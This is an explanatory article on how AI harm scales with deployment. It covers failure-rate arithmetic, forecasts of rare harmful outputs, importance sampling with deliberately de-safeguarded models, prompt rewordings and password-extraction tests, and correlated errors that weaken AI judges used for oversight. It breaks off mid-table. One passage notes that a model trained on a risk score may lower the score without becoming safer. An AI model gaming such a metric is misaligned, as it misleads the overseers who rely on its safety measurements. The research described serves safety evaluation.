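# How the risk of each use of an AI system changes with the scale of deployment

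## What does it mean for risk per use to depend on scale?

Deployment scale is how widely people and organisations use an AI system. One hospital ward may try out a program that summarises patient notes, while a search engine may show machine-written answers to a large part of the world's internet users. Before a release, developers and outside testers usually measure how often a system fails on a set of test cases. To estimate the risk to society of billions of real uses from a few thousand test runs, they usually multiply the failure rate by the number of uses. This proportional model assumes that every use carries the same risk, so total harm grows in proportion to use. The model fails when use of the same system by many other people and organisations makes each use more or less dangerous.

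### The usual calculation

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, calculates expected failures by multiplying the number of queries by the failure rate. Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so Broadwater gave each model ninety prompts from a safety benchmark, a hundred times each, and counted the bad answers. Gemma 3N E4B, a small model from Google, failed in 19.5 per cent of cases, which gives 19,504 expected failures per 100,000 queries. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B was 7,821. Counting only harmful answers as failures lowers the figures to 5,361 and 1,262 respectively.

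Broadwater calls the formula a first-order approximation. It assumes that uses are independent and conditions are fixed, and it leaves out "correlated, adaptive, or adversarial system behavior". The figure of 19,504 also depends on the prompts, which benchmark writers designed to draw out unsafe answers. Few people regularly make such requests, so the figure applies only to a stream of queries that resembles the test.

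The same points came up in a public dispute over Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The startup Oumi ran 4,326 searches for the New York Times, using a set of factual questions called SimpleQA. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the share of correct answers rose from 85 to 91 per cent after Google moved to its Gemini 3 model. In a passage quoted in beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google’s A.I. Overviews?*, the newspaper multiplied the error rate by Google's more than five trillion searches a year and concluded that Google must give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Other outlets reached different totals from the same test. TechSpot arrived at 57 million an hour, which fits an error rate of ten per cent on every search. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, gave 225 billion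 a year, or about 26 million an hour, which fits an error rate of nine per cent on only half of all searches.

Google objected that the benchmark contains errors and does not resemble what people look up. The second objection has some merit. SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model had already got wrong, so the error rate on ordinary searches is probably lower. The arithmetic in all of these articles is correct, but both of the numbers it uses are doubtful.

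Longer versions of the calculation also estimate financial losses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) estimates a yearly copyright liability by multiplying the annual number of queries by five factors: the share that try to get round a model's safeguards, the share of those that concern copyrighted material, the chance that the safeguards fail, the chance that a rights holder enforces a claim (about one in a thousand), and the resulting loss. The paper presents this as an illustration and says that no reliable estimate exists for one of the factors. Doubling the queries doubles the liability if all five factors stay the same. But the chance of enforcement may rise with scale, since a rights holder might well ignore a chatbot with ten thousand users and sue one with a billion.

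### Total harm, risk per use and marginal risk

Here n is the number of uses in some period, such as a year, and D(n) is the total expected harm from all of them, in money, injuries or another unit. To set a baseline for D(n), an assessor has to decide whether to count all harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened anyway. The Decoder points out, for example, that Oumi's test leaves open whether people would have found better answers without the summaries.

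Three further quantities follow from D(n):

- Risk per use is D(n)/n, the average.
- Marginal risk is D(n + 1) − D(n), the expected harm that one more use adds, including any harm it adds to other uses. For large n it is close to the slope D′(n).
- Scale elasticity is the percentage by which total harm rises when use rises by one per cent. As a formula it is n·D′(n)/D(n), which equals marginal risk divided by risk per use.

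In the proportional model, D(n) = c·n for some constant c, so risk per use and marginal risk both equal c and the elasticity is 1. Risk per use rises with n when the elasticity is above 1, because an additional use then adds more risk than the average use, and falls when the elasticity is below 1.

Suppose a system is used a million times a year and each use causes one cent of expected harm, for a total of $10,000 a year. Suppose use then rises a hundredfold.

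| How D(n) grows | Scale elasticity | Total at 100 million uses | Risk per use | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As n | 1 | $1 million | 1 cent | 1 cent |
| As n to the power 1.5 | 1.5 | $10 million | 10 cents | 15 cents |
| As the square root of n | 0.5 | $100,000 | 0.1 cent | 0.05 cent |

An assessor who measured one cent of harm per use in the pilot and multiplied by the number of uses would forecast $1 million in each case. That is a tenth of the true harm if the exponent is 1.5, and ten times the true harm if it is one half. Marginal risk also includes a new use's effect on the risk of other uses, which average risk doesn't show. With the exponent of 1.5, the marginal risk is fifteen cents. Ten are the new use's own share of the harm, and the other five are the risk it adds across the hundred million existing uses. A customer who considers only the danger to themselves will overlook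 those five cents.

An elasticity can change with scale. Harm might grow in proportion to use up to some level and faster beyond it. You also can't tell from an elasticity above 1 why risk per use is rising. If doctors adopt a medical chatbot first and untrained patients follow, risk per use may rise with n because the later users are worse at spotting mistakes, even though no use makes any other more dangerous. Restricting who has access would help in that case, whereas a cap on total use would be poorly targeted.

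### Why correlation alone changes nothing on average

If use number i fails with probability p_i, the expected number of failures in n uses is p_1 + p_2 + … + p_n, however the failures are related. For example, a thousand uses that each have a one per cent chance of failure produce ten failures on average. If the failures are independent, the count is seldom below four or above seventeen. If instead a single hidden flaw breaks either all thousand uses or none, there is a 99 per cent chance that nothing fails and a one per cent chance that everything does.

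The chance of at least one failure does change, dropping from near certainty to one in a hundred, and the worst realistic event grows from about seventeen failures to a thousand. People often confuse these quantities with risk per use. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) gives the example of an AI system whose chance of causing harm in one interaction is low, while its chance of causing harm at least once during the year is much higher. Both can be true even if the system's risk per use stays the same.

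Not all of the stated conditions are therefore necessary for Broadwater's formula to give the correct expected number of failures. The probability of failure per use must be the same at a hundred million uses as it was in the test, but the failures don't have to be independent. Independence matters for the margin of error, which correlation can make too narrow, as Broadwater acknowledges. A finding that two AI systems tend to fail on the same cases is not, by itself, evidence that either has become more dangerous to use.

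Expected harm adds up in the same way whether or not failures are correlated, as long as the damage from one failure does not depend on how many others happen at the same time. If failures do more damage when they coincide, correlation affects expected harm.

### More frequent failures and costlier failures

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, defines the loss from failure within a single use, which can be a request, session, transaction or decision. The expected loss per use is the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure gets past the controls around the system and does harm, times the average severity of that harm. A human reviewer who catches most errors lowers the second probability but does not change the failure rate.

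Risk per use rises with scale only if at least one of these factors rises with n. Failures can become more likely, for instance because a popular system gives criminals more reason to work on breaking it. Each failure can also do more damage, for instance because a pharmacy that once kept a paper procedure for outages has let it lapse. Either factor can also fall as n grows. With more users, a developer may hear about a flaw sooner and repair it for everyone. *R-BED* adds that misuse or intended behaviour can cause harm without any technical failure. D(n) should include such cases, in which risk per use can rise because a larger share of uses is harmful or because each harmful use does more harm.

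*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar product for deliberate attacks. It models the yearly harm from a type of attack as the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success, and subtracts what the same formula gives for a world without AI. More attempts always mean more total harm, but they raise the risk per use only if attempts grow faster than ordinary use, so that attacks make up a larger part of the traffic. In the paper's central calculations for cyberattacks, AI raises the number of attempts and, for some kinds of attack, the success rate. The general formula allows harm per success to change too, but these calculations assume it stays fixed.

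Others doubt that adding up single harms is enough. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, distinguish the sum of harms to individuals from collective harm, which exceeds that sum. Their example is a leading language model whose consistent bias enters hiring, lending and content moderation together and distorts whole institutions. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe "diffusion effects", results of wide deployment that nobody can predict by examining the model alone. These arguments are conceptual and supply no elasticity, but they matter for testing because a laboratory test can estimate a failure rate under its own conditions without showing how that rate, or the damage per failure, will change once a hundred times as many people depend on the system.

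### When large events count for more

It depends partly on the decision-maker whether one event that harms a million people is worse than a million separate events that harm one person each. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models a fleet of AI agents (systems that take actions such as moving money) that all run on one model. Each agent's harm has a random part of its own and a part from a common shock, such as a bad update, that hits either every agent or none. The mean harm per agent is the same for any fleet size.

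The difference appears in expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few per cent of outcomes. Suppose the common shock has a one per cent probability and adds 100 units of harm per agent, and ignore the agents' own random harm. Mean harm per agent is 1. In the worst five per cent of outcomes the average is 20, because the shock accounts for one fifth of them, and a larger fleet does not reduce this average. If the agents instead failed independently, with the same probability and harm, the mean would still be 1, but the expected shortfall per agent would fall towards 1 in a very large fleet. Nagaraj and Lee also chose their parameters for illustration, and their result concerns the structure rather than the particular values.

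A decision-maker who cares only about average harm has no reason to prefer one fleet to the other. An insurer that would go bankrupt from a single huge loss has a strong reason to prefer one, as does a health ministry that could cope with scattered errors but not with every hospital failing on the same morning. This preference changes how much weight they give each outcome, but it doesn't change D(n). If a large event does more damage per failure, for example because there are too few technicians to repair everything at once, D(n) already includes the extra damage, and adding a penalty for size may count it twice.

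### What to count as scale

So far n has stood for uses. Scale has at least four measures, and they can move apart:

- Uses: one question typed into a chatbot.
- Users: one person who asks that chatbot questions all week.
- Market share: the fraction of a town's job applications that pass through the same screening program.
- Dependent organisations: a dental practice that can't book appointments when its AI receptionist is down.

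ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026) lists figures for ChatGPT's users (1.2 billion a week), its uses (1.5 billion images a week), and its size relative to a rival (about a fifth of Google's volume of search-like queries). Figures for dependence on ChatGPT are harder to find. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* cites OpenAI's February 2026 count of more than nine million paying business users, but that count doesn't measure how many firms would have to stop work during an outage.

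The choice of unit can create an apparent scale effect or hide a real one. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that people use ChatGPT more often over time. If the number of users doubles, the number of uses triples, and risk per use stays constant, total harm triples. The elasticity of total harm is then 1 with respect to uses but about 1.6 with respect to users. Rates also depend on the unit. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025) reports that 0.15 per cent of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while 0.05 per cent of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. These figures measure distress among users, not failures of the system, but multiplying the rate per user by the number of messages would still give a badly wrong total.

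Hacker and colleagues draw a related distinction between two European laws. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, singles out services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so its measure of spread is the number of people who use a service. The AI Act also takes into account how far a model spreads down the supply chain, into the services that other companies build on it.

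### One model under many products

That supply chain exists because of foundation models. PromptRiskDB's *Homogeneity and correlated failures*, citing Bommasani and colleagues, describes them as large machine-learning models that developers train on broad data and that others can adapt to many purposes. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models such as GPT-5, which processes text, images and audio, from systems such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat window, web access and other parts.

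Many products use the same few models because developing one is expensive. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Most firms that want a customer-service chatbot therefore rent access to another company's model, or download a publicly released one, and add their own instructions and data. Hacker and colleagues refer to hundreds of applications built on a single model.

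A product and its model can therefore have very different values of n. A regional bank's help desk may answer forty thousand questions a year and look small in any assessment by the bank. Forty thousand is the right number for a fault in the bank's own instructions, but for a fault in the model, n is the total use of every product built on that model, which the bank cannot observe.

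## What can a small test say about a very large deployment?

If an AI system does not change after release and people keep sending it the same mix of queries, the risk per use is constant and the proportional model holds. Even then, a test of a few thousand queries can miss a rare failure that may occur every day once millions of people use the system.

### The chance of at least one failure

If each use fails with probability p, independently of the others, all n uses go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

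A failure that happens once in a million uses has about a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing in a test of 1,000 queries. Ten million uses produce about ten such failures on average, and the chance of none is roughly one in 22,000. The risk per use stays at one in a million, so the scale elasticity is 1. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) write in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that larger scale increases risk, by which they mean the chance that at least one query goes wrong. That chance matters most where a single failure would be catastrophic.

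The formula gives nearly the same number as np, the expected count of failures, when np is well below 1, but the two diverge as np approaches 1. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a million queries a day with a one-in-a-million failure rate. It correctly gives an average of one harmful output a day, but it also puts the chance of at least one in a day at about 1. The formula gives 63 per cent, so more than a third of days would have no harmful output.

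### What a clean test rules out

A test without failures sets a limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in m independent trials is (1 − p)^m. That chance drops below 5 per cent once p exceeds roughly 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians therefore use 3/m as a 95 per cent upper bound on the rate.

If a system completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3 per cent, which would mean 30,000 failures over ten million uses. The same result is also compatible with ten failures, or none. Testers would need about three million trials without a failure to bring the bound down to one in a million.

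The 3/m rule assumes that testers notice every failure. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues searched about 700,000 samples of ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed only that their automated audit would reliably catch any new kind that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds at once. The lowest rate they could rule out was then about 2.9 in 100,000, nearly seven times the rate given by 3/m. A behaviour just below that rate could still occur some 28,000 times in a billion responses.

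### Measuring how close a query comes to failure

Brute-force testing soon becomes too expensive, so Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, try to get more information from each test query. A model's answers to the same query vary, so it may refuse a query 999 times and give a harmful answer on the thousandth. The elicitation probability of a query is the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. If a test samples only one answer per query, two queries can both pass even though one would get a harmful answer once in a billion tries and the other once in fifty.

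Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast the worst query in a much larger deployment:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries, either by collecting many answers or by reading the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model.
2. Turn each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). The probabilities of interest crowd together near zero, and the score spreads them out: one in a million becomes −2.63, one in a hundred −1.53 and one in two 0.37.
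3. Rank the scores and estimate what share of all queries would score at least as high as each one. For the highest of 1,000 scores the share is about 1/1,000, for the next about 2/1,000, and so on.
4. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score for the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the share 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected after release, and read off the score.

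Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of data, the highest value in a large sample approximately follows one of three distributions. In one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above a high level shrinks exponentially as the level rises, so the logarithm of the share falls along a straight line. Jones and colleagues motivate choosing the Gumbel by an analogy with how language models improve during training. The analogy is loose, and the main support for the method is how well the line fits.

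### Extending the line

Write S(ψ) for the share of queries that score above ψ. The fitted line is ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where a is negative. Let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds, so that S(Q(n)) = 1/n. Putting this into the line gives −ln n = a·Q(n) + b, and therefore

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues print this formula with −b in place of +b. That appears to be a slip, since it does not follow from their preceding line, and Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, have the plus sign. The constant drops out in any case when one compares two sample sizes. With k = −1/a,

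Q(n) = Q(m) + k·ln(n/m).

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries thus adds a fixed amount to the score. In terms of probabilities, going from m to n queries multiplies −ln p by (m/n)^k.

Suppose k is 1/4 and the worst of 1,000 test queries has an elicitation probability p of one in a million, so that −ln p is 13.8. A hundredfold increase in queries multiplies this by 100^(−1/4), or 0.316, which gives 4.37. The worst of the 100,000 queries would then have an elicitation probability of e^(−4.37), or about 1.3 per cent.

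| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −2.63 | 0.0001% |
| 10,000 | −2.05 | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | −1.47 | 1.3% |
| 1 million | −0.90 | 8.6% |
| 10 million | −0.32 | 25% |

The last column rises steeply because a larger deployment includes more of the dangerous queries, but they make up the same share of traffic at every scale, so risk per use does not rise. If the line also held for all rarer queries, the average elicitation probability would be about seven in ten million for any n.

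A small test can still get that average badly wrong. If the worst query in a test of 1,000 has a one-in-a-million probability of failure, the test average would be only about one in a billion, because some 95 per cent of the expected failures come from queries rarer than one in 10,000. An assessor who multiplied the test average by ten million uses would expect 0.01 failures instead of about seven. The forecast would be too low by a factor of several hundred, even though the proportional model is correct in this example.

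### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each one, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries. The researchers drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They did this for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both (the models before they were trained as assistants).

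The forecast came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query probability 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Because some misses were large, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about fifty. The average error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

For comparison, the researchers fitted a bell curve to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that −ln p has a log-normal distribution. Ordinary queries dominate this fit. Its average error was 2.4 orders of magnitude, and it underestimated the worst query 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the straight line. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a system that isn't ready.

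Jones and colleagues also forecast how often queries above a given danger level occur, using a test set that contained none. The straight-line method was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude on average, and the log-normal method by 3.3 to 4.0. The team then forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer when each query gets one random answer. The earlier formula still applies, but each query now has its own elicitation probability p_i, so the chance is 1 minus the product of all the (1 − p_i). That chance could be high even when no single query had a high elicitation probability.

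Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, because this takes little computation, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers collected whole answers and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere. In some cases, no test query reached an elicitation probability of one half but a later query did. The method predicted that later query's appearance in 75 per cent of these cases.

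All of this concerns deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths to predict how cold it is further down. Many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops abruptly, which can't be predicted from readings above it. A small test could similarly miss an abrupt change in risk at a much larger scale.

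Schwarzer and Niekum found something similar with real user prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and scored each by the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

The forecast error has three sources. The first is noise from the small number of top scores, which on average makes the forecast too high when the line is fitted to ten scores. The second is curvature: if the true tail bends away from the line, the forecast can miss in either direction. The third is a rare, dangerous kind of query that appears in deployment but not in the test, which makes the forecast too low. A statistical method that uses only common queries can't correct this last error if their scores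 carry little information about the rare ones.

This may explain why Jones and colleagues mostly saw overestimates. They generated all the queries for each substance by giving one model one set of instructions, so the queries were probably more alike than real users' requests.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model until its worst failures fall on the line, instead of changing the forecast. On the toxic prompts, this cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2 for a small model. They warn that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for example by putting the bad content later in its reply.

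### Finding rare answers with fewer samples

The forecast needs good elicitation probabilities, which take many samples to estimate when harmful answers are rare. Angell and colleagues first showed how much a test can miss if it samples only one answer per request. They gave 313 harmful requests to five openly available models, without trying to bypass the safeguards, and counted the requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

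| Model | One answer (most likely words) | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to avoid collecting 10,000 answers every time. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less, then draw answers from this unsafe version. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one.

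Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer with probability one in 10,000, and each harmful answer is a thousand times as likely in the unsafe version, so that one in ten of that version's answers is harmful. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 50 are harmful. Each has a weight of 1/1,000, so the estimate for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would contain no harmful answers about 95 per cent of the time.

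In practice the weights vary, and a few very large ones can spoil the estimate. The researchers therefore keep the unsafe version close to the original, for instance by letting it write only the first words of an answer. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from only the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards half-written answers that look likely to end in the rare event.

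The agreement with brute-force sampling was shown for only part of the range. The comparison excluded queries that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 samples, for which the 3/m rule gives only an upper bound of three in 10,000. Angell and colleagues report some estimates as low as five in a trillion. Those may be right, but sampling on this scale can't confirm them. The method also needs access to the model's internals and relies on another AI model to judge which answers are harmful.

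The wording of a request greatly affected the probability of harm. Another model rewrote 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, keeping roughly the same meaning. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of harm was about one in a million for one request for ways to spread hostility towards foreigners, but 19 per cent for a rewording of it. A benchmark with only one version of each question can therefore miss most of the risk from that question when people word it differently.

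Angell and colleagues then used 30 per cent of the 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70 per cent, and the predictions were close. The test was fairly easy, because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and, with 25 rewordings of each question, almost every question had some version in both groups.

### When the mix of queries changes

Each forecasting experiment draws its test queries and later queries from the same source. Jones and colleagues state this as an assumption and say they did not study changes in the mix of queries. Angell and colleagues guarantee it by splitting one set at random. In real use, the mix seldom stays this constant as a system spreads, because new users bring new tasks and wordings, and attackers may adapt to a popular system.

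A change in the mix of queries can greatly change the risk per use because failures tend to cluster. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that, in a very large family of school mathematics problems, a small set of inputs accounted for a disproportionate share of failures. Suppose one kind of query fails once in 100 times and makes up one in 10,000 queries during a pilot, while everything else fails once in ten million times. Risk per use is then 1.1 in a million. If wider use raises the share of the failure-prone kind to one in 1,000, risk per use rises to about ten in a million, although the system itself has not changed. If new users mostly ask other kinds of questions and the share falls to one in 100,000, risk per use drops to 0.2 in a million. A pilot test of 1,000 queries would have only about a one in ten chance of including any failure-prone queries.

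Schwarzer and Niekum tested how a change in the mix of prompts affects a forecast. They told a model to keep a password secret, then forecast how likely the most effective prompt was to extract it. When the test set contained only the mildest family of prompts and the deployment set contained the others, the squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. They also prove that two distributions of risk scores can be almost identical by standard measures, yet have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment. A small change in the mix that hardly affects the average may therefore make a forecast of the worst query badly wrong.

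Like Broadwater's failure rates, estimates for rare failures apply only to queries that resemble those in the test. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often models give extremely long or repetitive answers to artificially generated prompts. Their estimates varied substantially with the method used to generate the prompts. They advise readers to use the figures to compare models, not to estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

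The best evidence on how much the mix shifts in practice comes from ChatGPT. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues at OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and used the results to forecast how often 20 kinds of misbehaviour would occur after release. The median error across several releases was a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, but mainly because the simulated software environment differed from the real one.

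To isolate the effect of the mix of conversations, Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from the earlier GPT-5.2 period with its replies to conversations from its own period. The largest difference for any kind of misbehaviour was a factor of about 2.5. They also tried WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, which were still useful but gave a larger average error across models, a factor of 2.44 against 1.75 with recent conversations.

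These results support using past queries to estimate average rates when a new model replaces an old one in an established product. They give weaker support to forecasts for a system that spreads from a few thousand early users to a whole population. The sample excluded business accounts, coding agents and products that other companies build on the model. The 20 kinds of misbehaviour were also fairly common, at about 2 to 320 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, and OpenAI says the method cannot measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, developers can update a forecast with queries from each stage of a gradual release, but this works only if the dangerous kinds of query appear before the last stage.

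## How often do AI systems fail on the same cases?

Forecasts of rare failures usually concern one model that answers many queries, but several systems often handle the same case. For example, three banks may each use a program to assess the same loan applicant, and a hospital may use a second model to check the first one's summaries. Such arrangements protect people only if the systems fail on different cases.

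### Copies and different models

Firms that rent the same model run copies of it. Copies can still give different answers to the same question, and a setting called temperature controls how much they vary. Models from different developers may still share mistakes, since the developers trained them on much the same internet text by similar methods.

Copies of the same model fail on the same cases more often than different models do. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, compared repeated answers from one strong model with answers from six models of roughly similar accuracy. The correlation between errors was 0.80 for the repeated answers and 0.42 for the different models, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always fail together. Three combined answers were on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate when they came from different models than when they came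 from the same one.

### Measuring coincident errors

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, each with four options. Each model gets 20 wrong. They are both wrong on 12, and on 9 of those 12 they choose the same wrong option. Researchers describe this overlap in several ways:

- Agreement when both are wrong is 9 out of 12, or 75 per cent. Models that picked wrong options at random would agree a third of the time.
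- The correlation of error records compares two lists that have a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one. Independent models with these error rates would share only 4 failures (20 per cent of 20). The correlation is (0.12 − 0.04)/(0.2 × 0.8), or 0.5.
- Chance-adjusted agreement is (observed − expected)/(1 − expected). In its simplest form, it counts the questions on which the models are both right or both wrong. There are 84 of these and independence would give 68, so the result is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), again 0.5.

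*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refines the last of these into a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement). CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every option, not only its final choice.

The measures can give opposite results. If the two models shared a single failure and chose the same wrong option, their agreement when both are wrong would be 100 per cent, yet they would fail together less often than expected by chance. The correlation of error records does not depend on which wrong answer each model gave, which matters when one model checks another, because a different wrong answer at least shows that there is an error.

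### The effective number

A correlation is easier to interpret as a number of independent systems. Suppose N forecasters have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of every pair have correlation r. The variance of their average error is then σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. For M independent forecasters it would be σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

M = N/(1 + (N − 1)r).

Dividing the numerator and denominator of this formula by N gives 1/(r + (1 − r)/N). The term (1 − r)/N shrinks towards zero as N grows but never becomes negative, so for any positive r the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.5, two forecasters are equivalent to 1.33 independent ones, ten to 1.82, and a million to just under 2.

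*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. Each model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could raise that to at most about 2.6. The nine models' majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, against 71.8 per cent for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

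The formula assumes that every pair is equally correlated. Kohli checked the result with a method that doesn't need this assumption, dividing N by the largest eigenvalue of the table of correlations. That eigenvalue grows as more of the variation follows one common pattern. This method gave almost the same result, 2.16. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) uses a related formula with all the eigenvalues.

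Shared errors also limit the benefit of combining numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen small models made rough estimates of quantities, and the errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59. Thirty estimates with that correlation provide about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

### Shared errors across hundreds of models

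*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) surveys more than 350 models using two public leaderboards. The one from the company Hugging Face covers 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and Stanford's HELM covers 71 models and about 14,000 questions. When two models on HELM were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if each had picked a wrong answer at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

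Some pairs agreed much more often than that. On HELM, a Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the questions, and on those questions they gave the same wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. One would expect this much agreement from copies of a single model, so a customer who buys from two companies can't be sure of getting two different systems.

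Kim and colleagues also looked for features that predict whether two models will give the same wrong answer. On Hugging Face, when both models were wrong, they agreed 6.6 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and a shared architecture added another 7.6 points. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while a rise of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy added about 5.5. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Goel and colleagues also found that errors become more alike as models become more capable.

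Part of this overlap in errors may have a fairly innocent explanation: strong models get the easy questions right, so their remaining errors may come mostly from questions with one very tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some are closer to the truth than others.

Developers often use one model to judge another's answers. If both make the same mistake, the judge marks it as correct. In the same study, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, particularly those from the same company. They understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself.

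In the hiring test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Measured against human ratings, the errors of models from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65 at average accuracy. That may be somewhat too high, since any mistake by the human rater counts as an error for both models. In simulated labour markets based on these ratings, a fair number of applicants got no interview anywhere, even when firms used different models. Among the markets with AI screening, firms hired the best applicants least often when they all used the same model, and most often when they used recent models from several companies. The errors of these recent models were more alike than those of randomly chosen models, but their higher accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

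### Ten copies in a prediction market

In a prediction market, traders bet on the answer to a question, and the price combines their opinions. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, simulated a market in which ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one copy working alone. Forty copies were still equivalent to fewer than 1.5 independent forecasters.

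The researchers also measured copies and mixtures of four small models from different developers. The average correlation was 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. With a correlation of 0.40, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation between copies to preference training. Developers usually teach a model to predict text, then to imitate example answers, and then, in preference training, to favour the kind of answer people prefer. A common method for this last stage is direct preference optimisation, which shows the model pairs of answers and raises the probability of the preferred one. Some developers have published versions of a model from before and after this stage, so researchers can compare them directly.

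| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
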